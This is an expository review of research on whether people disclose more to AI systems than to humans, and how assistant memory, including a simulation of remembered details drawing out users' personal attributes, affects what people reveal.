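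Participants wrote more to Sam and felt they had disclosed more to it. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotion, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the label seems to have affected their responses even though most doubted it. The sample was very small, with only 22 people, and some may have responded in the way they thought the researchers wanted.

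### A hidden AI and a labelled one

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) varied the label and the partner separately, and with many more people. They adapted a 45-minute procedure that Aron and colleagues had used to bring strangers closer. In the new 15-minute online version, 492 students at German universities answered eight questions in writing, and after each one read their partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small talk, while others got deep talk, with questions such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued most in a friendship.

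The partners' answers were all written in advance. Six students had answered the questions in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, an older Google language model, had written answers for six invented students. Its one-sentence prompt did not ask it to be warm or open. The software inserted short waits to make the exchange feel real, but no partner responded to anything a participant had written, so differences between the partners can't come from better listening.

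In the first study, Kleinert and colleagues told all 322 participants that their partner was human. Afterwards the participants rated their closeness on a nine-point scale of overlapping circles. The averages were:

| | Partner's answers by a human | Partner's answers by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |

After deep talk, people felt significantly closer to the hidden AI than to the real students (p = .028). After small talk, they felt closer to the students, but the difference was not significant (p = .091). Kleinert and colleagues had expected people to feel closer to the students after both kinds of talk, with the larger difference after deep talk. They had also expected deep talk to create more closeness than small talk, as Aron and colleagues had found, but the difference was not significant when they combined the results for both kinds of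 partner.

The AI's answers revealed more than the real students' did. Kleinert and colleagues measured this with software that calculates the share of words about oneself, emotions and other people. In deep talk, the AI's invented students scored 38.0 and the real students 32.3, with answers of similar length. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that an invented student, unlike a real person, risks nothing by opening up to a stranger. Participants who read the AI's answers also disclosed slightly more themselves (34.8 against 33.3, p = .049), although they did not write more.

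Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more (r = 0.24) and disclosed a little more to them (r = 0.18), though the second correlation is weak, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in what participants disclosed. The experiment used only twelve sets of deep-talk answers, six by humans and six by the AI. These may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how well they were written, so the AI's openness may not have caused the closeness. The participants' own disclosure was not significantly related to how close they felt, although the article's discussion treats it as if it were. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that an open partner leads people to disclose more, and less to the idea that people felt closer because they had disclosed more themselves.

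The second study tested how people respond when they believe their partner is an AI. It used only deep talk and covered 334 students, about half of them from the first study. Some now read the AI's answers labeled as AI, and others read human answers falsely labeled as AI. The AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, regardless of who had written the answers. People who believed they were dealing with an AI still felt about a point closer at the end than at the start.

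The article's full title adds that the AI does better "only when labelled as human". This claim is stronger than the statistics support, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = .155). The AI label clearly lowered closeness to both human and AI partners.

Whether an AI label reduces disclosure depends on whether we count disclosing words or their share of the text. People wrote 182 words on average with a partner labelled as an AI and 198 with one labelled as human. About 34 per cent of the words were disclosing in both cases, so people with an AI-labelled partner wrote roughly 8 per cent fewer disclosing words. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign that people were less motivated to engage with an AI.

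The AI-labelled condition is the relevant one for people who use products like ChatGPT, but it still differs from ordinary use. Assistants don't usually claim to have treasured memories, and the earlier experiments suggest that such claims can put people off.

### What people say they confide, and what they type

Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to confide in. Someone with a secret can tell a spouse, a colleague, an assistant or no one. A modest average difference in how much people disclose to matched human and machine partners may therefore matter less than the one secret a person would tell only to a machine.

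Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,400 people in Japan that asked whether respondents had consulted generative AI about "matters that I cannot tell others". It also asked whether they used AI because it isn't human, so they needn't worry about what it thinks, and whether they felt that it reasoned as they did. Among people who agreed with neither idea, 8.9 per cent had consulted it about such matters. The figure was 40.7 per cent among the 91 people who gave that reason but didn't feel that the AI reasoned as they did, and more than half among the 61 who agreed with both.

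This is what the fear-of-judgement explanation predicts, but the survey can't show that it is correct. Respondents answered only once, about behaviour they had to recall. Someone who has already told an AI a secret may well pick "it isn't human" afterwards to make sense of having done so. Shibuya had to measure each of these ideas with one or two ready-made survey items, and describes the results as associations.

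The same figures also show that this explanation is incomplete. Of the 289 respondents who had told the AI something they couldn't tell others, 220 (about three-quarters) did not select its not being human as a reason. Some may have felt relieved to be talking to a machine without selecting that reason. Others presumably had simpler reasons, such as wanting an answer at midnight.

Chat logs show what people typed, so they don't depend on people's memories. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators offered free access to the models in return for permission to publish the chats. The researchers took 5,000 English conversations, each from a different internet address. They used GPT-4 to classify the tasks and subjects, and a separate program to find identifying details such as names and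 email addresses.

A program that searches for personal details, such as names and addresses, flagged more than 70 per cent of the WildChat queries, even though the dataset's creators had already tried to remove such details. That figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves, because the program also flags the names of organisations and fictional characters. But some of the details were real, including a passport number. Almost 15 per cent of queries touched on sensitive subjects that such a search misses, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

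Little of this looks like confiding. Emotions and mental health came up in 2.0 per cent of conversations, personal relationships in 3.3 per cent and health care in 4.1 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for money and company business. Identifying details appeared in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of requests to edit code, because people pasted in whole documents. Ruth did the same in March when she gave the assistant her email to shorten. Sharing documents this way broadens the record without requiring any trust, and it often exposes other people too, as when one user pasted in a named colleague's negotiating position.

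WildChat is an unusual sample. Users needed no account, which may have attracted some who wanted to hide what they were doing, and the collection contains a great deal of erotic fiction. Others may have held back because they knew researchers would publish the chats. The chats were with models from 2023 and 2024, and people's habits have probably changed since. Nobody knows what these users were telling their friends, so there is no human comparison.

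Newer studies of real chats have looked more closely at the depth of disclosure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages to companion chatbots into three levels: no mention of the user, a mention without sensitive content, and sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content. The model's labels agreed with those of three human readers 92 per cent of the time. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses a finer scale, from public facts through habits and preferences to information that would leave the speaker exposed. It grades statements by sensitivity, regardless of subject.

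### Why the results conflict

Most of these findings fit together if people disclose when their wish to tell a listener something outweighs their fear of what might follow. Talking to a machine lowers the fear, but it often lowers the wish too, because many people see little point in telling a story to something that can't enjoy it. People should therefore disclose more to machines about stigmatised subjects, where fear is the main obstacle, and more to other people about harmless subjects, where there is little fear to remove.

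The experiments roughly follow this pattern. The computer forms did best with sexual behaviour, mental health and other subjects that people hide. Warren-Smith and colleagues asked about work and personal goals, and Kleinert and colleagues asked about treasured memories, all subjects that few people are ashamed of. By the same reasoning, Ruth might tell an assistant about her bad ear before she told the head of her school, but still save the story of the choir's disastrous concert for a friend. The near-zero average in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis could result from opposite effects for different subjects cancelling out. They found no significant variation between the studies, but a test on only nine studies could easily miss it.

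How much people disclose also depends on who the human is. In Gratch and colleagues' research, the human was an unseen observer who offered no company and might be critical. In Kleinert and colleagues' research, it was another student answering the same questions. Studies that seem to disagree about humans and machines were therefore partly comparing different kinds of human. People would probably be more careful if the "human" label suggested surveillance and more talkative if it suggested a companion.

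The studies also measured different things. Suppose Ruth ticks "yes" on a form that asks whether she has hidden a health problem from her employer. A survey researcher would record an important admission, while a researcher who counts words would record a single word. The software that Kleinert and colleagues used would give "I love my family" a very high score, because nearly every word is about the speaker, a feeling or other people, but would score "Deaf in left ear since March" near zero. In Warren-Smith and colleagues' experiment, participants used more words with the supposed human but expressed more emotion to the chatbot, so which of the two was told more depends on the measure.

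Anonymity may be the most important difference between these studies and an assistant with persistent memory. Gnambs and Kaspar left out surveys that identified their respondents, because earlier research had found the computer's advantage only when people were anonymous. The soldiers in Lucas and colleagues' study were wary of the official form because of where their answers would go, regardless of what any reader thought of them. People who fill in an anonymous form never hear about their answers again. But if an assistant knows Ruth's name and mentions her ear in June, she can no longer assume that what she typed in March has disappeared, even though the assistant may be just as incapable of judging her.

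## Does being remembered make people disclose more?

Being remembered could make Ruth more open or more guarded, and only studies of real users can show which reaction is more common.

It is hard to test whether being remembered makes people disclose more, because memory can't affect people until they come back, and people who keep coming back may open up for other reasons. After three months with an assistant that remembers them, a user may also have grown used to the assistant and found it helpful. To separate these effects, researchers need a comparison group of people who return just as often to an assistant that forgets them.

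### Memory or repeated use?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best experiment of this kind. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to an assistant about their relationships with other people. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of the assistant. The control version started afresh every day. The memory version received a summary of all the person's earlier sessions. The survey version remembered no conversations but had a description of the person, drawn from a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand about their personality, hobbies, recent life events and much else.

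Memory had no apparent effect on participants' own ratings. After each session, they rated how much they agreed that the conversation had been "intimate or deep". These ratings rose by about 0.11 points a day on a seven-point scale, at much the same rate in every group. At the end, participants rated how much they had disclosed about topics such as their deepest feelings and what they felt guilty about, and the memory and control groups differed by 0.004 points. Participants felt closer to the assistant with each session, but they felt about as close to the version with memory (4.18 out of 7) as to the control version (4.16).

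Memory didn't make people regret sharing more either. But they answered that question before learning which version they had used, so we don't know how they would have felt after seeing what the assistant had kept.

The transcripts gave a different result. A language model split what participants wrote into single statements and counted those that revealed a feeling, an opinion, an experience or a fact about the writer. The count rose by 0.156 a day in the control group and by a further 0.096 a day in the memory group (p = .011). The published averages and slopes imply roughly these numbers of disclosures per conversation:

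| | Control version | Memory version |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Fifth day | 3.35 | 3.84 |

The memory group's count rose by about 1.0 over the five days, but the control group's rose by 0.6 without memory, so more than half of the memory group's increase would probably have happened anyway. The assigned topics may explain some of the increase in both groups. On the first day people described an ideal relationship, and on the fourth they recalled a time when someone had hurt them.

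The extra increase with memory is fairly weak evidence that being remembered makes people disclose more. Akbulut and colleagues did not preregister the number of disclosures as an outcome, and they did not correct this test for the many others they ran. Averaged over the five days, the memory group made about 10 per cent more disclosures than the control group, but this difference just missed significance after correction (p = .052).

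The growth of the gap is stronger evidence that memory increases disclosure than its average size is. The memory version had different instructions from the control version even on the first day, before it had anything to remember, and these seem to have affected people. Participants new to the memory version were less willing to act on its advice than those new to the control version. The instructions could also explain a gap in disclosure on the first day. But that gap was small and then widened, as we would expect if the accumulating memory was responsible.

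The additional disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences, both defined broadly enough that "That movie is terrible" counted as an opinion and "I went to the market" as an experience. Memory therefore seems to have increased how much people said about themselves, with little sign that it made what they said more private. This may be why participants didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have shared more without noticing, which is possible, but sharing more opinions and everyday experiences needn't make a conversation feel more intimate. Intimacy ratings rose 0.04 of a point a day faster with memory, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

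The count may also understate how much new information the memory group gave compared with the group without memory. A user whose assistant forgets that she is divorced has to tell it again in a later conversation, and the count includes each repetition.

The effect may also have been small because the assistant said little about what it remembered. It was instructed to personalise subtly, for example by calling the library a good, quiet spot without adding that the user likes quiet places, and not to say that it had a summary of past conversations. People still noticed that the replies suited them, but the experiment was closer to a test of using memories silently than of mentioning them. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, removing the mentions of remembered details from a reply eliminated most of memory's effect on the user's next message.

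The survey version did not settle whether it matters that the assistant learned the details from the user in conversation. Its users disclosed neither significantly more than the control group nor significantly less than the memory group.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and longer trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the work on social reward hacking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or government policy, and whether the model could see their earlier chats.

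Access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. This counts against one way memory might increase disclosure, which is by making people like the assistant more. Akbulut and colleagues add that the chat history in this trial did lead people to see the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool.

The subject of conversation had a clearer effect. Each week, people rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal information, and the average was a high 68 out of 100. It was 2.5 points higher with the relationship-seeking models than with the relationship-avoiding ones, and 6.7 points higher among people who discussed emotional subjects than among those who discussed policy. Comfort grew more in the emotional group, which widened the gap between subjects from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth.

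Repeated use of companion chatbots doesn't always increase disclosure. Marita Skjuve and colleagues (2022) followed 25 users of the companion app Replika for twelve weeks and found that they tended to disclose more widely and deeply as the relationship developed, though not at a steady rate. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, an older chatbot with mostly prewritten replies, seven times over three weeks, and found that self-disclosure fell.

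Neither study compared a chatbot that remembers with one that forgets, so we can't tell whether memory explains the difference between their results. Replika promises to remember its users, but it often forgot important things. Its users had also chosen a companion for themselves, whereas Mitsuku's were taking part in an experiment. A simpler explanation than memory is that people open up over time if they find the conversations rewarding, and lose interest if they don't.

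### Asking after an old complaint

Memory made a much larger difference in South Korea, where a voice chatbot called CareCall makes weekly check-in calls to people who live alone, most of them middle-aged or older and on low incomes. Local officials follow up on worrying answers. CareCall had no memory until September 2022, when a new version began keeping short notes about each person's health, meals, sleep, pets and outings. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 576 calls to 66 people who had the new version with 676 calls to 81 people who had the old one.

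In the transcripts, one man told the version of CareCall without memory that he had chronic leg pain after back surgery. It kept asking whether he had discomfort anywhere, and he repeated that his back and legs hurt. A woman using the version with memory said in her first call that she had pain all over because she was old, and that it wasn't easy to describe. In the third call, CareCall asked about the insomnia she had mentioned, and she said she had had it for about 15 years and had seen a psychiatrist, but that the medication no longer worked. Later she talked about her asthma, her heart disease and a knee replacement she couldn't afford.

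The researchers counted 59 detailed statements about health problems per 100 calls with memory and 27 without. For medical treatment, the figures were 32 and 14. But people using the memory version gave fewer details about physical activity (12 against 22) and made fewer remarks of any kind about sleep. CareCall ended each call after at most 15 exchanges, so more talk about health left less room for other topics. Its developers had also given health priority in the conversations they used to train the memory version. Memory therefore moved the conversation towards health, although people also gave more details in total.

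We can't attribute these differences to memory alone, because the researchers did not assign people at random. Everyone in a given municipality had the same version, and each version was used in only two municipalities. The people in one place may have been sicker or more talkative than those in another. Calls with the old version also began in spring, while those with the new version began in autumn, which might explain why people with the old version said more about walks and exercise.

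The researchers' choice of whom to analyse is also a problem. Of the 95 people in the memory group, they dropped two who had rarely answered the phone and another 27 because CareCall had never brought up a memory in their first ten weeks. CareCall can only bring up what a person has told it, so the second exclusion tends to remove people who say little. The researchers could not apply the same rule to the other group, so its quiet members stayed in the analysis.

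To see how this could inflate the effect, suppose memory made no difference. In both groups, seven people in ten give one detail about their health in each call, and the other three say "fine" and hang up. Each group averages 0.7 details per call. If we remove the quiet people from only the memory group, its average rises to 1.0, and memory appears to have increased disclosure by more than 40 per cent.

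The selection probably exaggerates the difference, but it can't account for all of it. The people who remained in the memory group had about nine calls each. If the 27 people who were dropped had had as many calls and never disclosed anything about their health, including them would lower the group's figure from 59 to about 42 per 100 calls, still well above the other group's 27.

Within the memory group, Jo and colleagues also found that people gave 7.7 per cent more details per call for each additional time CareCall had brought up a memory. Getting used to the calls is unlikely to explain this, because the number of calls a person had received made little difference to most kinds of disclosure. But having more to disclose could instead lead CareCall to bring up more memories, since somebody who develops new ailments has more to tell and gives CareCall more to ask about.

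Perhaps the specific question mattered more than being remembered. "How does your leg feel?" invites a fuller answer than "How are you?", and Pineda and colleagues' factory robot study showed how much a direct prompt can increase disclosure. A stranger who happened to ask the same question might have heard as much. But CareCall needed memory to know which question to ask, so memory would still contribute under this explanation.

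What an assistant brings up can also influence the conversation without increasing disclosure much. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 60 adults a stress-management chatbot that remembered their conversations. For half of them, the chatbot also received data from a ring that tracked their sleep, heart rate and movement. This version referred to people's physical activity in 72 per cent of sessions, but words about the body made up only slightly more of what its users wrote (1.76 per cent, against 1.45 per cent in the other group). The two groups had answered different flyers, one of which advertised the ring, so even this small difference may reflect who signed up. Both versions remembered conversations, so the study can't show what would have happened without that memory.

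### Feeling remembered

Many of CareCall's users thanked it for remembering, and one woman said it was more caring than people were, since even a family can't remember everything. Users may have told it more because they felt remembered, not only because it asked better questions. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) studied this feeling directly by having 24 university students talk to a voice assistant for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. From the second session on, the assistant opened by mentioning something from an earlier one. After each session, the students rated how well it remembered them, how comfortable they were discussing personal matters and a wide range of topics, and how much they had enjoyed themselves.

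The researchers then tested whether feeling remembered in one session predicted comfort in the next:

comfort next time = *a* + 0.165 × (feeling remembered now) + *b* × (comfort now) + *c* × (session number)

Here *a* is a separate constant for each student, so the equation compares students only with themselves. When a student felt remembered one point more than usual on the seven-point scale, her comfort in the next session was 0.165 points higher than her current comfort would predict (p = .001). The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tested twenty such links between ratings.

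Each additional point of comfort with disclosing also went with 0.497 points more enjoyment. Multiplying this by the figure linking feeling remembered to comfort gives 0.082, the estimated effect of feeling remembered on later enjoyment through comfort with disclosing. Apart from this, feeling remembered had almost no estimated effect on enjoyment. However, the students rated comfort and enjoyment at the same time, so enjoying the session may have made them feel comfortable, rather than the reverse.

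Every student talked to an assistant with memory, so we can't tell from the experiment what memory adds. Students told the assistant they were readier to confide after sessions in which they felt more remembered. But they also felt more remembered if they had enjoyed the previous session or found the assistant familiar, so the feeling didn't depend only on the software. Half of the score for feeling remembered came from a question about whether the assistant "understands me", so feeling understood may explain the result as much as being remembered does. That would fit the idea that responsiveness encourages disclosure. The students only rated their comfort, so we don't know whether they actually revealed more.

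People may disclose less when an assistant forgets what they told it. One student said the assistant had forgotten her cat's name and asked the same questions again. After that, she stopped trying to build a relationship with it and treated the sessions as practice speaking English. She might not have been disappointed if the assistant had never claimed to remember the cat.

Students in that experiment couldn't say whether they would have felt differently if the assistant hadn't mentioned what it remembered. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) varied this in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people told a chatbot how often they flossed and what stopped them. When they came back, one version of the chatbot mentioned only in general terms that they had talked before, another quoted their earlier answers word for word,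 and a third paraphrased them.

People found the chatbot more engaging and more intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased them, but they did not write longer answers. Quoting people word for word also made them worry more that the chatbot was collecting too much about them. This was the only clear difference across six privacy questions, and on average people in every group disagreed that they had privacy concerns. The chatbot also followed a script about flossing, which is a dull subject, so people had few chances to volunteer anything.

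Interviews with 15 of the participants suggest that a chatbot can also inhibit people by not mentioning what they said before. One who had used the general version thought his answers didn't matter to it. Another kept her sentences simple because she doubted it could follow anything complicated. When the researchers described all three versions, everyone ranked the general one last. Ten people preferred paraphrases, which they found more natural, and five preferred exact quotation, some because they trusted their own words more than a chatbot's version of them.

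### A stranger who promises to forget

Some people may confide more readily if they expect a chatbot to forget. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans chat with a chatbot for a few minutes on each of two days. It introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger who would not remember what they said, and to the others as a friendly companion who would remember and get to know them. On the second day, the companion version also displayed the first day's chat. The chatbot asked about loneliness and lost relationships on one day and about books, music, sport and cooking on the other, in randomised order.

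People rated how comfortable they felt disclosing, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the emotional questions, the averages were:

| | Stranger who forgets | Companion who remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional questions on the first day | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| Emotional questions on the second day | 6.04 | 5.87 |

The difference was significant only when the emotional questions came first. Several people found it intrusive for a new companion to start by asking about their loneliness. Participants who had talked about books and music the day before were about equally comfortable with either chatbot, and they enjoyed the emotional conversation more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77). Social penetration theory predicts roughly this pattern for lasting relationships, but not for one-time encounters with strangers.

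The companion had not yet remembered anything on the first day, so the lower comfort must come from its announcement that it *would* remember, or from something else in its introduction. Unlike the companion, the stranger also promised that forgetting would help it stay free of judgement, and people may have responded to that reassurance more than to the forgetting. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and each figure in the table comes from only about thirty people.

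We can't tell from this experiment whether people revealed more to the stranger. They wrote an average of 86 words in answer to its emotional questions and 73 in answer to the companion's, but the difference was not significant (p = .10), and the researchers did not read the answers. The stranger had said it would not remember, and some participants said they had been more open because they believed nothing would be kept. That belief was false, since the researchers recorded the answers.

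### Who opens up, and when

The experiments suggest that memory by itself increases disclosure slightly, and that the increase is larger when an assistant uses its memory to ask about something the person is still dealing with. The evidence for the small effect is one exploratory result from a good randomised trial. The evidence for the larger one is a big difference between groups that were not randomly assigned. None of the studies shows that memory makes what people disclose more private. The CareCall results came closest to showing this, but many of the additional details its users gave were about pills and appointments.

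Timing probably matters as well. An assistant that announces its memory and then immediately asks about painful subjects may make people uncomfortable, but starting with harmless subjects seems to avoid this. Most users of general-purpose assistants start with harmless subjects anyway. Ruth had used hers to shorten emails and find recipes before it mentioned her ear, so she had less reason to be wary of it than a study participant using an unfamiliar chatbot.

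The people who welcome memory most seem to be those with a lasting problem and few people who ask about it. One CareCall user put off his errands on Tuesday afternoons so he wouldn't miss its call. But the researchers recruited their interviewees through flyers at community centres, and nearly all had been taking the calls for ten months, so anyone who disliked being remembered could have stopped answering long before the interviews. Some users lost interest when CareCall kept asking about a chronic illness that never changed.

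Others welcome memory because it lets them say less. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), seven disabled people were glad they didn't have to explain their condition or their bodies again in every conversation. One was pleased that an assistant had remembered their weight when they discussed doses of medicine. For these people, memory could reduce the number of disclosures in each conversation without making the record less detailed. A study that counts only what people say in each session would then miss the more important measure, how much new information they add.

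The same interviews suggest why people react so differently to the same technology. Participants told assistants more or less than they told other people depending on whether they thought of the information as going to the assistant or to the company that runs it. Someone who thinks mainly about the assistant may take a remembered detail as a sign of attention, while someone who thinks about the company is reminded that it stores what they say. If both kinds of people took part in an experiment, their reactions could partly cancel out and leave a small average effect like the one Akbulut and colleagues found, but none of the trials tested this.

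We also can't tell how long the effect lasts. If the gap in Akbulut and colleagues' trial had kept growing at the same rate, it would have doubled by the tenth day, but the novelty of a remembering assistant may wear off. Kirk and colleagues found that people's enthusiasm for warm, relationship-seeking models declined over four weeks. Even four weeks is short, since an assistant might remember someone for years.

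The trials may also underestimate memory's effect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose personal subjects for people to discuss. If an assistant asks about a painful relationship, most people will say something about it whether or not the assistant remembers them, so memory can add less. Ruth usually asks her assistant for a quiz or a restaurant, and a remembered detail may be the only reason anything personal comes up.

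## How can remembered details draw out further details?

Kaneko and colleagues simulated everyday requests like these, with eighty conversations per user, far more than in any of the human trials. They found a loop in which the assistant uses earlier details in its replies, users confirm them or leave them uncorrected, and the next summary records the result, which gives the assistant more to bring up later.

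### Two records of the same person

The researchers based each of the 300 simulated users on one real respondent to the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire. They took 24 attributes from each respondent's answers, including age, occupation, income, place of birth, marital status, citizenship, disability and health insurance. They chose the 300 to cover uncommon answers as well as common ones, so the group is more varied than the American population.

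Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, played the users. For each conversation, it received the person's attributes, a summary of what they had already told the assistant, and a plausible request for someone in those circumstances. In the basic version of the experiment, nobody instructed it to confide or hold back.

Four other models played the assistant in separate runs: Luna, Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Their instructions were only to give helpful, accurate and concise replies. After every conversation, the assistant's model summarised what the user had said about themselves and what they had asked for, and the software added the summary to the record. With memory switched on, the assistant read all the earlier summaries before replying. With memory off, it still wrote summaries but never read them during a conversation.

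Both settings used the same people and the same requests, and the assistant kept a record in both, so the researchers had two full records of each person. Any consistent difference between the two records had to come from the assistant's use of its record during the conversations.

### Measuring leakage

Every five sessions, the assistant's model read the record and guessed all 24 attributes. For each one it picked a value from a list or answered "undetermined", which counted as wrong. Leakage is the weighted share of attributes it got right:

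*L* = Σ *w*ₐ × (1 if the guess for attribute *a* is right, otherwise 0)

The weights stop closely related attributes from counting twice. If we know that someone is married, we can nearly always infer their household type, so guessing both correctly is hardly more difficult than guessing one. For each pair of attributes, Kaneko and colleagues calculated a number *r* between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (each determines the other). An attribute's raw weight is 1 / (1 + the sum of its *r* values with all the others). They then divided each raw weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

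Suppose we track only three things about Ruth: her marital status, her type of household and whether she has served in the military. Let *r* be 0.5 between the first two and zero for the other pairs. The raw weights are then 1/1.5, 1/1.5 and 1, which become 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7 when scaled to sum to 1. If a model correctly guesses her marital status and household but answers "undetermined" for military service, leakage is 4/7, or 57 per cent. If it gets her marital status and military service right but her household wrong, leakage is 5/7, or 71 per cent, because those two facts overlap less.

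After 80 sessions, leakage was higher with memory for every model:

| Assistant's model | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 56% | 51% |
| Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

If all 24 attributes had equal weight, each would count for about four percentage points, so using memory would have exposed between one and two more attributes per person. Most of the leakage happened without memory, because people's requests already reveal a lot and some attributes have only two possible values, so a model will often guess them correctly. However, the gap between the settings widened as the sessions went on, and it appeared even though users wrote less when memory was on (212 words per session with Luna, against 241).

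Someone who stole the record could use a better model to read it. When the researchers gave the same records to Gemini 3.1 Pro, leakage for Terra's users was 70 per cent with memory and 61 per cent without. Across all four assistants, stronger models recovered more both with and without memory, and the gap between the two was at least as large as before.

### From record to reply and back

Kaneko and colleagues illustrate the loop with a user who mentions changing shifts. In a version with some invented details, Owen asks for meals he can reheat at work and mentions that his shifts keep changing. This goes into the summary. Weeks later he asks how to fit in a dental appointment, and the assistant suggests the afternoon after his last night shift, although Owen never said he worked nights. He answers that this should be fine as long as the ward's rota is out by then.

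Owen is thinking about his teeth, but he has not disputed that he works night shifts, and he has added that he works on a ward. Both details go into the record. In a later conversation about holiday dates, the assistant tells him to ask the ward manager, and he replies that porters have to go through the facilities office. The record, which at first held only a clue to his occupation, now contains the occupation itself, one of the 24 attributes.

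The assistant never asked Owen what he did for a living. The phrase "the afternoon after your last night shift" presupposes that he works night shifts. Linguists have studied why people react to such phrases as Owen did. *CREPE* (2022), a study of questions that rest on false assumptions, explains that a presupposition stays in the background because the speaker treats it as something both parties already know. To object, the listener has to leave the subject and deny something nobody has quite asserted. Few people bother if the error makes no difference to the dentist. Listeners tend to let the presupposition stand as settled, which the philosopher David Lewis called accommodation.

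A remark about someone's life can also work as a question. *Fishing for information* (Turowetz, 2023) describes the sociologist Anita Pomerantz's research on people who "fish" by reporting their own limited view of something the listener knows better. In one recorded call, a woman tells her friend that she tried to phone all day and the line was busy for hours. She doesn't ask why, but her friend can take her as wanting to know. Owen likewise knows more about his shifts than the assistant does, so a remark about them invites him to confirm it or fill in the rest.

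Kaneko and colleagues checked each step of the loop by labelling replies and reactions in sessions 40 to 80. With memory on, 38.1 per cent of the assistant's replies mentioned a detail that came only from an earlier session; without memory, the figure was zero by definition. With memory on, 18.5 per cent of the user's messages after the opening one stated or confirmed the value of an attribute, compared with 12.1 per cent without memory. The researchers adjusted these two percentages for a message's position in the conversation, because conversations with memory were shorter.

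The first session served as a placebo because the memory was still empty, so the assistant received identical inputs in both settings. Users stated an attribute in 14.3 and 13.9 per cent of their messages, a difference small enough to be chance. The opening messages of later sessions were another check, because users wrote them before the assistant had said anything that day, and the rates again hardly differed (21.2 against 20.5 per cent). Users disclosed more only after the assistant had replied from memory.

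Nearly all of the increase came from users confirming or elaborating on what the assistant had just mentioned, which rose from 1.2 to 3.0 instances per 1,000 words. Answers to open questions stayed at 1.9, and disclosures that nothing in the previous reply had prompted barely changed (7.3 and 7.7). Users stated the exact value of an attribute for the first time in 2.1 of every 100 messages with memory and 1.2 without, but almost all of that difference involved attributes they had already hinted at. For attributes they had never hinted at, the figures were 0.6 and 0.5. In these simulations, memory mostly turned clues into definite facts, as it did with Owen's job.

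### Why the effect builds up

Mentioning a remembered detail may affect only the message that follows. For example, Owen may confirm his shifts once, with no further effect. The loop is self-reinforcing only if his confirmation leads to further mentions in later sessions, and those draw out still more details.

To tell these apart, the researchers first measured the effect on a single message. They took replies that contained a mention, had a model delete every mention and leave the rest of the advice unchanged, and generated the user's next message again. The share of those messages that stated an attribute fell from 20.3 to 16.8 per cent. When they regenerated the reply without any memory, the share fell only a little further, to 15.9 per cent. Presuppositions appear to matter about as much as explicit mentions, meaning plain statements and requests for confirmation. By a looser measure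 that also counts clues, 49.8 per cent of the next messages disclosed something. This fell to 47.2 per cent with only the explicit mentions removed, 47.0 with only the presuppositions removed, and 45.3 with both removed.

Next they continued the simulations from session 40 for another ten sessions. They randomly divided each user's attributes into three groups, keeping closely related ones together. In every reply, an editing model removed all mentions of the first group, removed only the explicit mentions of the second, and left the third alone. If a mention affected only the next message, the number of first disclosures should have fallen by the amount the single-message test predicted, but it fell by about twice as much.

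Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting 100 mentions prevents five disclosures in users' next messages and about ten in total over ten sessions. Later mentions would have prompted the other five, but the assistant never made them because the record stayed vaguer. When the researchers removed only the explicit mentions, the excess over the prediction also grew during the ten sessions, as we would expect if each pass through the loop makes the next more likely.

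This is the study's most important result because it implies that short experiments will underestimate memory's effect. A trial comparing single conversations would record only the first five disclosures in this example.

### Correcting, refusing and ignoring

A user who dislikes it when the assistant mentions a remembered detail can correct the detail if it is wrong, decline to discuss it, or ignore the mention. None of these reliably keeps the information out of the record.

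When users correct an assistant's mistake, they replace it with accurate information. When the assistant sent Owen to the ward manager, he could correct it only by explaining how things work for porters. Users corrected 31 per cent of the wrong details that the assistant carried forward from earlier sessions, and each correction gave it information about the attribute it had got wrong.

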